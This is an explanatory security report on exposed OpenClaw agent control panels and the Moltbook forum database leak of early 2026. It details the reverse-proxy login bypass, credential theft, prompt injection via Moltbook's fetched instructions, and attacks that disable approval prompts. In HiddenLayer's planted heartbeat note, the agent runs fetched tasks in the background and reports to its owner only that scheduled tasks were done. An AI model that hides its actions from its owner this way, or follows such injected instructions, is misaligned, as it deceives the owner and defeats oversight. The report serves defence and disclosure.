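# Exposed OpenClaw Control Panels and the Moltbook Key Leak of Early 2026

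## What were OpenClaw and Moltbook, and what was found in early 2026?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets a language model work as a personal assistant on its owner's computer and online accounts. Moltbook is an internet forum, laid out much like Reddit, where only such assistants are supposed to post and people can only read. Both became famous in the last week of January 2026, and security researchers found ways into both at about the same time. Many people running OpenClaw had left its control panel, the web page used to operate the program, reachable from the public internet, and strangers could get into some of those panels without a password. Moltbook had left its whole database open for anyone to read and change.

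The exposed control panels and the Moltbook leak were separate failures, by different parties, in different software. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote OpenClaw, and each owner installs and configures a separate copy. An open control panel therefore put one owner's machine and accounts at risk, and closing it was largely up to that owner. Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, launched Moltbook, a single website with a single database. The open database put every account on the forum at risk at once, but Moltbook's team could close it for everybody in an evening. The two incidents are easy to confuse because many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, the forum takes its name from one of OpenClaw's old names, and one researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, appears in both.

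### OpenClaw and what its owners hand over

An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or running commands. OpenClaw is an agent that its owner talks to through ordinary chat apps. Steinberger wrote in the OpenClaw blog post announcing its current name that it works from WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack and Teams, and that the owner can run it on a laptop, a home server or a rented server in a data centre. He presents this as a matter of ownership, because the owner's data is not kept on a software company's machines. It also means that no software company's security staff look after the machine. A rented server, unlike most laptops, usually has its own address on the public internet.

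OpenClaw had four earlier names, so reports from January 2026 about Clawdbot or Moltbot refer to the same software. Simon Willison (2026), a British software developer, traced the names through the project's code history. The program began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in January. Anthropic then objected that the name resembled that of its chatbot, Claude, and Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026. Three days later he renamed the program OpenClaw, this time by choice, writing that Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

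Much of the agent's appeal is the range of things it can do. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes people using it to send e-mail, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars, and book and check into flights. When Willison asked his own copy on 1 February to list its tools, its answer included reading and changing files, using the command line, searching the web and controlling a browser. Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026) also relays a case in which the agent received a voice message, converted it to another audio format, found a key for OpenAI's services, and used the key to get the message transcribed.

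Such feats depend on access the owner has granted. A typical owner connects one or more messaging accounts, lets the program read and write files and run commands, and stores credentials for e-mail and other services where the program can use them. Some people bought a separate Mac mini to run the program, so that a mishap could not wreck their main computer. Willison was unconvinced, because they still connected their private e-mail and data to it.

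### The gateway and the control panel

The gateway connects the parts of OpenClaw. *What is OpenClaw?*, a guide on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes it as a process that runs all the time on a machine the owner controls. If the owner types "Check me in for tomorrow's flight" into Telegram, Telegram delivers the message to the gateway, which sends it to a language model along with earlier conversation and a description of the available tools. The model usually runs on the computers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to open the airline's website. The gateway carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This exchange repeats until the model produces a final answer, which the gateway posts to Telegram.

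The model decides what to do, and the gateway holds the credentials and carries out the actions. The guide calls the machine that runs the gateway the "trust boundary". Anyone who controls that machine, or can give the gateway orders, controls the assistant.

The control panel is one way to give the agent orders. The gateway serves this page to the owner's web browser, by default only on the same computer. OpenClaw's *Control UI*, the official documentation as it stood in May 2026, lists what the owner can do there: chat with the agent, read past conversations, connect messaging accounts, install skills (downloadable packages of instructions and files that give the agent a new ability), schedule tasks, edit the configuration file, follow the logs, and set which commands the agent may run without asking first. A few of these features may have been added after January, but Willison's screenshot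 of 1 February shows that the panel was already an administrator's console, with sections for chat, messaging channels, scheduled jobs, skills, configuration and logs.

### API keys, and why it matters whose they are

An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service as a particular account. For example, a small shop might have a program that books a courier whenever an order comes in. With each booking, the program sends the shop's key, a long random string issued by the courier company. The courier's computer uses the key to find the shop's account, books the van and adds the price to the shop's monthly bill. It doesn't check who sent the key, so a stranger who copies it can book vans too, and the shop pays until somebody notices and cancels the key.

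In early 2026, "API keys" referred to at least two kinds of key, and what a thief could do with one depended on the service that issued it. A provider key belongs to an account with a model company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. An OpenClaw owner stores one so that the gateway can send requests to the model. The company bills the owner for each use, so a thief who has the key can spend the owner's money. A forum key is issued by Moltbook to each agent. Anyone who has it can post, comment and send messages on Moltbook as that agent, but the key alone gives no access to anything else, including the owner's computer, e-mail or Anthropic account.

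The cloud-security company Wiz published the main technical account of the database leak, *Hacking Moltbook*, which gives the figure "1.5M API keys" directly under its title. These were keys to the Moltbook forum, a detail that is easy to miss in the headlines. Wiz also found some OpenAI keys in the same database, but only because agents had shared them in private messages.

### Moltbook and its regular visitors

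*Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Schlicht said he wanted his own agent to do more than answer e-mail. He and the agent coded a forum where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind." Agents there write posts, comment, vote, and gather in topic groups called submolts. Willison found a lot of science-fiction musing about consciousness and some practical notes, such as one agent's account of how it came to operate an Android phone remotely.

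Agents join Moltbook through a skill. The owner sends the agent a link to Moltbook's instructions, and the agent saves them and sends the site a registration request with a name and a short description. According to a copy of the instructions on ClawHub, the public catalogue of OpenClaw skills, the site returns a forum key, a claim link and a verification code. The agent passes the claim link to its owner, who posts a tweet to confirm ownership, and the account goes live. Every later request needs the forum key, so the instructions recommend that the agent save it in a file on its own machine. Moltbook also stored the key in its database.

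The tweet connects an account with a person on X, but it does not test whether a language model writes the posts. Wiz found that Moltbook had no other check for this. The site also did not limit how fast anyone could register. The agent total on its front page, which counted sign-ups rather than separate assistants, rose from 32,912 in Willison's screenshot of 30 January to about 1.5 million within days. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the database, told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million of them.

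An agent that has joined is meant to keep coming back. OpenClaw has a feature called the heartbeat, a list of tasks that the agent goes through at intervals without a prompt from its owner. Moltbook's joining instructions direct the agent to add an entry to that list: if four hours or more have passed since the last visit, fetch a certain page from Moltbook, follow what is on it, and note the time. (Schlicht has put the usual interval at nearer half an hour.)

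A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's post as text in the same stream, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text where a model will read it, to make the model follow the instructions of whoever wrote it instead of its owner's. Agents on Moltbook routinely read strangers' posts, and they also fetched standing instructions from a page that the site's operator could rewrite at any time. On 30 January, the day before the reports about the database, Willison wrote that everyone had better hope the site's owner never turned on its users and the site was never compromised.

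### The findings of January and February

O'Reilly, a hacker who works at the security firm Dvuln, was among the first to write publicly about exposed control panels. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* covers three experiments that he described on X. In one, he showed that an outsider could get into someone's OpenClaw through a part exposed to the public internet, then reach whatever the owner had connected, including Signal messages. In another, he published a harmless skill with hidden content in the skill catalogue and inflated its download count by 4,000 to make it look trustworthy. He also uploaded an image file to the catalogue that ran his own code. He called the underlying mistakes decades old. The panels were exposed largely because of "proxy trust issues", in which the gateway treated visitors from the internet as the owner using the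 same machine. O'Reilly also said that Steinberger responded at once and began issuing fixes.

An exposed instance is a copy of OpenClaw that can be reached from the public internet. It is called open if strangers can get in without a credential. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted more than 21,000 exposed instances on 31 January. Most of them required a token, a kind of password.

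O'Reilly then found the fault in Moltbook as well. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* first reported it on 31 January. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media's reporters confirmed that anyone could take the forum keys. Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, independently found the same fault. The database lacked Row Level Security, the rules that decide which rows each visitor may read or change. In an interview with Nolan (2026) for *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, Nagli called it "a very simple exposure" that Wiz had seen in many other applications built by AI coding tools.

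| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger publishes the first version of OpenClaw, as Warelay |
| About 23 to 25 January 2026 | First public reports of exposed control panels, O'Reilly's among them |
| 27 January | Clawdbot becomes Moltbot |
| 27 or 28 January | Schlicht launches Moltbook (Censys gives the 27th, other accounts the 28th) |
| 30 January | Moltbot becomes OpenClaw |
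| 31 January | 404 Media reports the open Moltbook database; Nagli contacts Moltbook at 21:48 UTC |
| 1 February | Moltbook secures the last exposed tables at 01:00 UTC |
| 2 February | Wiz publishes its findings |
| February | Security companies publish larger internet scans for OpenClaw |

Both projects continued after the episode. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and in July a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, introduced itself as OpenClaw's steward, with a full-time staff and Steinberger still making the technical decisions. Meta bought Moltbook in March, and the forum remains online.

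## Why could strangers reach private control panels without a password?

A stranger could open someone's control panel if the gateway was reachable from the internet and required no credential. A fresh installation on an ordinary computer was normally not reachable from the internet. Owners made it reachable, for instance by putting a web server in front of the gateway to use the panel away from home. The "proxy trust issues" that O'Reilly described arose in such setups.

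### Trust in the same machine

A program that accepts network connections listens at an address and a port, a number that distinguishes it from other programs on the machine. The gateway uses port 18789 for both the control panel's web page and the live connection that carries the page's commands. By default, it listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to connect to itself, so other machines can't reach it directly.

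The gateway had two checks on new connections, according to *Security*, a page from just after the January repairs in the manual for Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then named. One was a token or password, and the other was pairing, in which the owner approves each new browser or device once. To save the owner trouble, the gateway automatically approved pairing for connections from its own machine. Until 26 January 2026, the token was also optional for these connections. The earlier manual, which was replaced that day, warned that if no login was configured, any program on the same machine could connect and change the gateway's settings.

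Accepting connections from 127.0.0.1 without a password is reasonable on a laptop, since software running under the owner's account can usually read the owner's files anyway. But it is safe only if those connections really begin on that machine.

### One request through a reverse proxy

An owner who runs OpenClaw on a rented server may want to open the panel from a phone, but the phone can't reach the gateway because it listens on loopback. A common solution is a reverse proxy such as nginx or Caddy, a web server that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program, often on the same machine. The proxy can also encrypt the traffic, which was useful because at the time the panel could create the identity used in pairing only over an encrypted connection or on the machine itself.

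Now a stranger comes across the server:

1. The stranger's browser sends a request to the server's public address, and the proxy accepts it.
2. The proxy opens a second connection, to port 18789, and passes the request along. This connection runs from the server to itself, so the sender's address on it is 127.0.0.1.
3. Many proxies also add a line giving the original visitor's address. This is the forwarded-address header, usually named X-Forwarded-For or X-Real-IP.
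4. The gateway looks up the sender's address in its trusted-proxies setting, a list of the proxies whose headers it may rely on. The list is empty unless the owner has filled it in. The gateway therefore ignores the header and takes 127.0.0.1 as the visitor's address.
5. The gateway classes the stranger as a local user and approves the browser without asking the owner. If the owner has set no token or password, the stranger now has the control panel.

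The gateway was right to ignore the forwarding header, because any visitor can send one that gives 127.0.0.1 as the original address. The header can be trusted only when it comes from a proxy that the owner controls, and the manual tells owners to make the proxy overwrite whatever the visitor sent. But a request with a forwarding header has very probably passed through a proxy, so the connection's source address does not show where the visitor is. The gateway's mistake was to rely on that address anyway.

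The merged repair by O'Reilly and Steinberger (2026), *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, explains that all external connections counted as local, "potentially bypassing authentication and auto-approving device pairing". The code and the manual suggest that a stranger could get in with no credential only if the owner's gateway was also running without a login. O'Reilly's repair refuses proxied visitors outright only where the gateway has no login configured, and the manual, before and after the repairs, says that setting a token makes every client authenticate, including those on loopback. An owner who had a token and a carelessly configured proxy lost the pairing check, but visitors still needed the token. *Caught in the Wild*, an analysis by Fogel and Cohen (2026) for the company Pillar Security, makes the broader claim that connections through an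 unlisted proxy bypassed the login entirely.

### A login that defaulted to "none"

OpenClaw's gateway required a password if the owner had set one, or a token if the owner had set only a token. If the owner had set neither, the gateway fell back to a mode called "none" and admitted anyone who could connect, which engineers call failing open. Since the repairs, it has failed closed by default, refusing connections until the owner supplies a credential.

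The gateway's code fell back to no authentication, which Fogel and Cohen describe as the default, but owners who followed the setup wizard would normally have had a login. The old manual says that the wizard "now generates a token by default", even for loopback, and warns that skipping the wizard or removing the login leaves the gateway open. The word "now" suggests that earlier versions of the wizard did not generate one. Setup also let owners turn the login off, until a change titled *fix: remove unsupported gateway auth off option* removed that choice. Gateways without a login therefore probably belonged to people who had set them up early or by hand, or who had declined the token.

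### Listening on every address

A reverse proxy was one route in from the internet. The gateway could also listen at 0.0.0.0, which stands for all of a machine's network addresses. This usually opens the gateway to other devices in the house if the computer is behind a home router, but it can open the gateway to the internet if the machine is a rented server with a public address.

Docker makes this setting hard to avoid. It runs a program in a container, an isolated environment with its own network addresses and its own loopback. A browser on the same physical computer could not reach a gateway that listened only on the container's loopback, so the project's Docker configuration makes the gateway listen on all addresses. Whether outsiders can reach it then depends on how the owner connects the container's port to the outside. OpenClaw's manual page *Network exposure*, as of October 2026,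 explains that ports published through Docker follow their own forwarding rules, so a port may stay open even after the owner blocks it in the server's ordinary firewall.

Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw listened on all network interfaces by default. *Beyond the Hype*, a scan report by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, states that it did so "out of the box" and should have defaulted to loopback. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated the claim on 9 February. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a code review published on GitHub, calls the claim misleading. The reviewer found that in version 2026.2.6-3 the ordinary installation listened on loopback, while the supplied Docker Compose file, a ready-made recipe for starting the container, set the program to listen on all addresses. The review acknowledges that older versions may have been more permissive.

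The project's own files settle most of the dispute:

| Version or date | Ordinary installation | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026, just after 2026.1.24-2 | Loopback, according to both the code and the manual | The January files cited here do not settle it |
| 2026.2.6-3, early February | Loopback | All addresses in the Compose file |
| 2026.2.15, mid-February | Loopback, according to the project's security policy | The quoted policy gives only the general default |
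| October 2026 | Loopback | All addresses when the program detects a container and the owner has chosen nothing else |

The January entry is based on the code O'Reilly was repairing, where the built-in security check treats a missing listening setting as loopback. SecurityScorecard was therefore wrong about ordinary installations from late January on, including the version current when its report came out, but right about Docker at that time. These files don't show how the November and December versions behaved.

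A gateway that listened on all addresses normally still required a password. Even before the repairs of 26 January, it would not start on any address other than loopback if its login mode was "none". The anonymous guide *Network Security* says that in rare cases the gateway cannot use loopback and falls back to all addresses, but that a start-up check stops this too. So a Docker installation would typically have been exposed but still have required a login, like most instances in the Censys scan of 31 January. The open panels of January were more likely behind proxies, where the gateway itself listened on loopback and so passed the start-up check.

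An ordinary reverse proxy was enough to let outsiders reach a control panel that required no login on loopback. The code review omits this risk and lists administration without a login on loopback as a design choice, dangerous only if another vulnerability lets an outsider send requests from the same machine. That description was also out of date, because the reviewed version of the gateway already required a login even on loopback.

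Under OpenClaw's security policy for version 2026.2.15, the web interface is for local use only, and public internet exposure is outside the scope of vulnerability reports. The policy fairly describes the software's intended use, but many owners were clearly using it differently.

### The repairs of January

Fogel and Cohen reconstructed the order of the repairs from the project's code history. Two entries involve Tailscale, a service that connects a person's devices in a private network and can send the gateway the identity of whoever is connecting.

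| Date in January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 | Fixed a way around the login in the Tailscale option |
| 19 | Removed an older connection method, the Bridge protocol |
| 20 | Enforced roles for connecting programs and an approved list for nodes, the further devices attached to a gateway |
| 21 | Enforced secure login for the control panel |
| 26 | Stopped treating visitors through unlisted proxies as local (O'Reilly's repair) |
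| 26 | Required a login by default, except where Tailscale supplies the visitor's identity |
| 26 | Removed the login mode "none" |

The work began before O'Reilly's findings drew attention to the panels, but the three changes that directly affect passwordless entry all date from 26 January.

After O'Reilly's fix, the gateway no longer treats a visitor as local if the request has a forwarding header and comes from an address that is not on the trusted list, even if that address is local. If the gateway also has no login, it refuses the connection. The fix also added configuration instructions for the owner to the log and a section on reverse proxies to the manual.

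This works only if the proxy adds a header. *fix: harden gateway auth defaults*, the change that removed "none", also dealt with proxies that add nothing. Each browser request includes the name of the requested site. The owner's browser, on the same machine, requests "localhost", whereas a stranger's browser requests the server's public name. After the change, the gateway treated a loopback connection that requested a public name as remote, with an exception for Tailscale names. A connection through a proxy that added no header and rewrote the site's name to the local one would still have counted as local, but with "none" removed, the visitor would have needed a token.

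These are the dates on which the code changed, and owners' machines did not change with it. The project's changelog still listed the new login rules as unreleased on 26 January, so owners had to wait for the next version and then install it. (SecurityScorecard found weeks later that most of the panels it identified still ran older versions.)

A later change by the contributor gumadeiras, *Security: default gateway auth bootstrap and explicit mode none*, restored "none" for owners who deliberately choose it on loopback. Previously, "none" had applied when an owner configured nothing. The change also made the gateway generate and save a token at start-up if it lacked one. The handling of proxies became stricter too. According to the October manual, a gateway that uses a token or password now rejects control-panel connections through an unlisted proxy on the same machine, even if the visitor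 has the right credential.

### The same assumption in a webhook

In February, the same trust in loopback addresses turned up in OpenClaw's webhook for BlueBubbles, an optional plugin that handles iMessage traffic. A webhook is a web address where one service delivers notices to another. The owner could protect this one with a password, but according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has a webhook auth bypass* (2026), it treated any request from a loopback address as already authenticated. Behind a reverse proxy, the webhook would again accept requests from anyone.

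This flaw was worse than the control-panel fault in one respect, because it overrode a password that the owner had set. Its reach was much smaller, since the plugin is not part of a standard configuration and only owners who had exposed the webhook through a proxy were at risk. An outsider could inject fake messages and reactions, which the agent would receive as incoming iMessage events, but could not read anything directly through the flaw. Version 2026.2.12 removed the loopback exemption. The developers then planned a second safeguard for the following release, which would make the webhook reject any request that came through a proxy without a password.

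The same release fixed the reverse mistake. GitLab's advisory database describes a helper for OpenClaw's browser extension that treated 0.0.0.0, which means all addresses, as loopback. If the owner's settings contained that address, the helper could listen for connections from the whole network while the code treated it as private. The January repairs had corrected the gateway's main connection, but other parts of the program used separate checks for what counted as local.

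### How scanners recognise a panel

Search engines such as Shodan and Censys made the panels easy to find, though owners may have assumed that nobody would come across one page on a rented server. These search engines connect to addresses across the internet, store what each server sends back, and let users search the results. The stored reply includes the web page's title. OpenClaw's panel had a distinctive title, which changed with the program's name from "Clawdbot Control" to "Moltbot Control" and then "OpenClaw Control". Anyone who searched for those titles got a list of servers.

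SecurityScorecard also searched by favicon, the small icon shown on a browser tab. Every copy of the program from the same period serves the same icon file, so a scanner can reduce the file to a short fingerprint and look for matches. The company then found associated domains through public records of website certificates, which contain site names. Title and icon searches don't depend on port 18789, so they can find panels behind a reverse proxy, which usually appear on the standard port for websites.

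The title also gives a rough date for the software. In SecurityScorecard's title search, 39.5 percent of panels still had the Clawdbot name and 38.5 percent had the Moltbot name. The GitHub review concludes that this combined 78 percent predates the login change of 26 January. That is very likely wrong for the Moltbot panels, because the program only took that name on 27 January. They lacked some later security patches but should already have had the new login rules.

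The gateway sends the control panel page to any browser that requests it, then checks the token when the page tries to open its live connection. A scanner that reads only the page's title or icon therefore gets the same result from a locked panel as from an open one.

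## What could a stranger do through an open control panel?

A stranger at an open control panel could read what the agent had stored, give it orders as if they were the owner, and change what the owner saw through the agent. Most of the evidence comes from O'Reilly, who got into several panels in January 2026 and described the results in an X post titled *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls*. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit, turned the post into a step-by-step case study (AML.CS0048, dated 25 January) in ATLAS, its database of attacks on AI systems.

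### What O'Reilly found

O'Reilly searched Shodan for the page title "Clawdbot Control" and found hundreds of panels. HackingPassion's *Three Names in Four Days and 1,800 Servers Leaking Credentials* puts the number above 1,800, which conflicts with the "hundreds" in every other account. According to the same article, eight panels were completely open, 47 had a working login, and the rest fell somewhere in between.

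The figure of eight is uncertain, partly because the article gets other details wrong, such as the port the panel uses. A title search also finds locked and open panels alike, so O'Reilly would have had to try each one, and he could hardly have tried 1,800 in a few days. Eight and 47 are more likely his results for the panels he examined one by one. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) gives no numbers but describes much the same pattern, with many panels properly secured and a few letting anyone run commands.

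According to MITRE, the panels he got into held provider keys for Anthropic, Telegram bot tokens (secrets that each control one automated Telegram account), Slack credentials and codes for linking devices to Signal. HackingPassion also lists OpenAI keys and months of private chat history. OpenClaw's configuration file stored the credentials in plain text, and the panel displayed that file.

The case study puts O'Reilly's actions in this order:

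1. He found the panels through Shodan.
2. He used the reverse-proxy fault to get past the login.
3. He opened the configuration and found the credentials.
4. He typed messages to the agent in the panel's chat window.
5. He asked for the file containing the agent's standing instructions, and the agent printed it.
6. He asked for the environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a running program, and found more secrets for other services.
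7. He got the agent to use its command-line tool as root, the all-powerful administrator account on a Linux system.

The second step is uncertain. MITRE writes that the fault let O'Reilly into panels with authentication switched on, but the code he later fixed suggests that an owner's token still kept visitors out.

The case study includes three further steps that O'Reilly could have taken but did not: tampering with the owner's chat history, copying whole conversation histories out of the connected messaging apps, and sending messages in the owner's name. MITRE therefore classes the case as an exercise, its label for a researcher's demonstration, rather than an incident. MITRE also attributes the tampering to the stolen Anthropic keys, which must be a mistake, because the chat history is on the gateway and an intruder would need the panel, not a provider key, to change it.

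### The agency's server and the Signal account

One of the two servers O'Reilly described belonged to an agency, and its AI agent ran commands for a stranger with root (administrator) access. O'Reilly wanted to warn the owner, but the agent could not tell him whom to contact. This is probably the server MITRE means when it reports root access in "at least one instance", though MITRE does not name it.

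The gateway decides who may use the panel, and the model receives anything typed there as a message from the owner. Once the gateway had let O'Reilly in, nothing in the conversation marked him as an outsider, so the agent had little reason to refuse him.

The other case involved Signal, a messenger that encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Someone had connected a Signal account to an OpenClaw server on the public internet, and the codes for linking new devices to the account were in files that anyone could read. A device linked with such a code, usually shown as a QR image, can read the account's messages despite the encryption. HackingPassion concludes that anyone could have scanned the codes and gained full access to the person's messages.

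That conclusion is doubtful. Signal normally has the new device display the code, and the owner scans it with their phone to link the device. A stranger who scanned a code left on the server would have been offering to link their own account to the server, which does not reveal the owner's messages. MITRE lists the codes among O'Reilly's findings but does not say that he used one.

An intruder at the panel could read messages from a connected account, because OpenClaw was meant to receive them and they passed through the gateway in readable form. *Moltbot Unmasked*, a report by the scanning company Modat, describes a more serious kind of leak. Several machines running OpenClaw had folders open to the web that contained identity files for Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp. Such files can hold the keys a device uses to prove that it belongs to an account, and a thief who copies them may be able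 to pose as that device.

### Reading, acting and altering

Suppose the owner of a small design firm has connected an agent to Slack, WhatsApp and email, and a stranger gets into the control panel.

The stranger can first read the configuration file, which contains the credentials, and the chat history, which may contain contracts, a passport scan and the name of the person who pays the firm's bills. O'Reilly told Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, that an intruder could collect the conversation history from every connected platform, including attachments. Reading is the best documented of the three powers, since O'Reilly saw other people's credentials and private conversations.

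Next, the stranger can act as the owner. From the chat history, the stranger knows how the owner writes to the bookkeeper. The stranger tells the agent, in ordinary English, to message the bookkeeper on Slack and explain that a supplier has a new bank account. The stranger doesn't need the Slack password or any knowledge of how Slack's programming interface works. If the owner connected a personal account, the message arrives under the owner's name in a conversation that the bookkeeper already trusts. (If the owner set up a separate bot account, the message carries the bot's name, which may be less convincing.)

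A stranger could also use the agent's other tools, for example to copy or delete files or run programs. O'Reilly demonstrated this by getting an agent to run commands. He did not send messages as anyone else, although the same access would have allowed it.

The stranger can also alter what the owner sees. The bookkeeper writes back on Slack to ask whether the new account number is right. The owner rarely opens Slack now, because the agent summarises it every morning. The stranger has told the agent to leave out the bookkeeper's messages, so the summary looks normal. O'Reilly described this as control of the agent's "perception layer" and said an intruder could hide certain messages or change replies before the owner read them.

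An intruder has this power only to the extent that the owner relies on the agent. An owner who opens Slack directly will find the bookkeeper's question, and probably the forged message too. O'Reilly does not appear to have altered anything on someone else's server, so his case suggests only that an intruder could do so.

An experiment by the security company HiddenLayer suggests what a stranger could do through an open panel. According to MITRE, the researchers planted a note in OpenClaw's heartbeat file, which the program adds to the model's instructions. The note instructed the agent to fetch tasks from the researchers' server whenever the owner greeted it, carry them out in the background, and report only that it had completed the scheduled tasks. The owner would not have learned from that message what the agent had done. HiddenLayer planted the note through a web page that the agent read,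 but someone at an open panel could have told the agent to write it.

### How this differs from a leaked password

A thief who steals an e-mail password normally gets one account. Signing in from an unfamiliar device may trigger a warning or a request for a second code, and the owner can usually shut the thief out by changing the password and signing out every device. The theft can still be disastrous because an e-mail account can often be used to reset other passwords, but the thief has to take over those accounts one at a time and risks being noticed each time.

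An open control panel gave an intruder access to all the connected accounts at once. The owner had already signed in to them, so the intruder didn't have to get past a password or a second code. The activity would also come from the machine that normally used those accounts. O'Reilly warned, according to Krebs on Security, that data stolen through the agent's existing connections would look like normal traffic. A service such as Slack might therefore not alert the owner.

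Recovery was also harder, because adding a password to the panel locked the intruder out of it but didn't disable the keys they had already copied. The owner had to cancel each key with the company that issued it, such as Anthropic for the Anthropic key or Telegram for the bot token. The intruder could also have used the panel to schedule tasks or install skills, or had the agent edit its own instruction files, so the owner had to check for changes that might keep the agent following the intruder's instructions.

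### What limited an intruder

According to MITRE, the root access in O'Reilly's case was inside the container that ran that copy of OpenClaw. A root user in a container can normally read and change everything in it, but can't reach the rest of the computer unless the owner has shared folders with the container, given it extra privileges or left some other way out. Constantinescu writes more broadly that a few panels let strangers run commands on the host system, sometimes with elevated privileges. That may describe other servers or be a looser account of the same one.

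A container protected the owner's other files much better than it protected the owner's accounts. The gateway needs its credentials to work, so they had to be inside the container, and O'Reilly found them there in the configuration and environment variables. If the owner had run the agent in a container on a spare computer, an intruder could not have reached the family photographs on the main computer but could still have read the owner's Slack messages.

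OpenClaw already had several safeguards, which Steinberger pointed to when critics raised the risks in January. According to It's FOSS, these were a sandbox mode that isolates the agent's commands, lists of permitted commands, and a built-in tool that checks an installation for security problems. The owner could also make the agent ask for approval before it ran risky commands. These settings could have stopped a visitor who only typed requests into the chat window.

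The safeguards were weaker against a visitor who knew the software, because the owner managed many of them through the gateway. Another of MITRE's case studies shows that an attacker with the gateway's token could turn off the approval prompts and move commands out of the container. An intruder with the same powers at an open panel could presumably have done the same. Approval prompts are more useful when the agent has made a mistake or read something malicious, since the owner is still the one answering them.

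In a 9 February report on its OpenClaw investigations, MITRE (2026) recommended human approval for an agent's actions and narrower permissions for its tools. The report also described agents with "no privilege boundaries or approval gates". That fits an installation whose owner had left everything permitted, but is too broad for OpenClaw as a whole, which did have approval prompts.

The firmest limits were outside OpenClaw, where an intruder at the panel could not change them. A Telegram bot token, for instance, controls the bot but not the owner's personal account. A Slack credential works only for the actions and channels that Slack has approved for it, and a spending cap set with the model company limits the bill from a stolen provider key. O'Reilly told 404 Media that an agent that only needs to read code, for example, should not be able to change the servers that run a company's live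 service. He also advised owners to run agents in isolated environments, so that a break-in does less damage.

James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he would not be comfortable using agents like OpenClaw without isolating them, for example in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) on a separate network with strict firewall rules. He thought a lot of people were just starting the program on their laptops, but it is unclear how many owners took such precautions.

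Narrow permissions also limit what the agent can do for its owner. "Every useful capability is also an attack surface," O'Reilly told 404 Media, and he preferred to call the problem "manageable" rather than solvable. An owner who wants the agent to answer e-mail has to let it read and send e-mail, and a stranger at the control panel can then do both.

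## How many agents were exposed, and how many were open?

In the first days of February 2026, scanners could see roughly 17,000 to 25,000 OpenClaw control panels on the public internet. Other totals run as high as 600,000, but they combine results from many days, use a looser test, or have no stated method. The number of panels open to strangers is much less certain. The only published figure reportedly based on testing suggests that about one in eight were open, but it is available only second-hand.

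### The counts

Most accounts say O'Reilly's search in late January found hundreds of panels, but HackingPassion says it found more than 1,800. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), an October study of reported OpenClaw security problems, quotes an early report of "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", which fits the lower accounts better. Modat scanned between 26 and 28 January and found 635 panels. It also looked for machines that announced OpenClaw over multicast DNS, which devices on a home or office network use to find each other, and found 1,487. When Modat tried the ports these machines announced, it could reach a control panel from the internet on only 88 of them (6 percent).

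Censys's count then rose from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a report for the security-ratings company Bitsight, describes daily scans that began on 27 January. By the next day the number of instances had risen by 177 percent, just after Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked. In the first week of February the threat-hunting company Hunt.io published its own count in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), and Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (2026) gave the result of a Shodan search.

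On 9 February, SecurityScorecard reported 40,214 exposed instances on 28,663 addresses, the figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. By about the next day, the company was reporting 42,900 addresses, the figure in HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*. The total in a news report from the same week, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, probably came from SecurityScorecard's live dashboard, which the company refreshes every 15 minutes. Kasabji's *The OpenClaw security crisis* cites a separate study by the researcher Maor Dayan but doesn't give its date.

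Counts from March onwards disagree even more. On 24 March, Etay Maor of the network-security company Cato Networks (who is unconnected with Dayan's study) ran a Censys search during an interview with VentureBeat and found almost half a million instances. A week later, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reported 63,070, also from Censys. The highest total is in fanweixiao's undated *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, which summarizes a public list of exposed instances.

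| Date in 2026 | Source | Method | What the number counts | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 23 to 25 January | O'Reilly, in HackingPassion and other accounts | Shodan, page title | Panels | Hundreds, or over 1,800 |
| 1 to 27 January | Cruz | Bitsight's general internet scan | Distinct instances, cumulative | Almost 1,000 |
| 26 to 28 January | Modat | Search for web panels | Panels | 635 |
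| 28 January | Modat | Multicast DNS, then a check of the announced ports | Machines announcing OpenClaw; those with a reachable panel | 1,487; 88 |
| 31 January | Censys | Page title | Instances | 21,639 |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Page title | Instances | 17,590 |
| 4 February | Cyera | Shodan search | Servers | 24,478 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Daily scans of port 18789 | Distinct instances, cumulative | Over 30,000 |
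| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Page title | Instances | 24,034 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Icon | Instances; addresses | 40,214; 28,663 |
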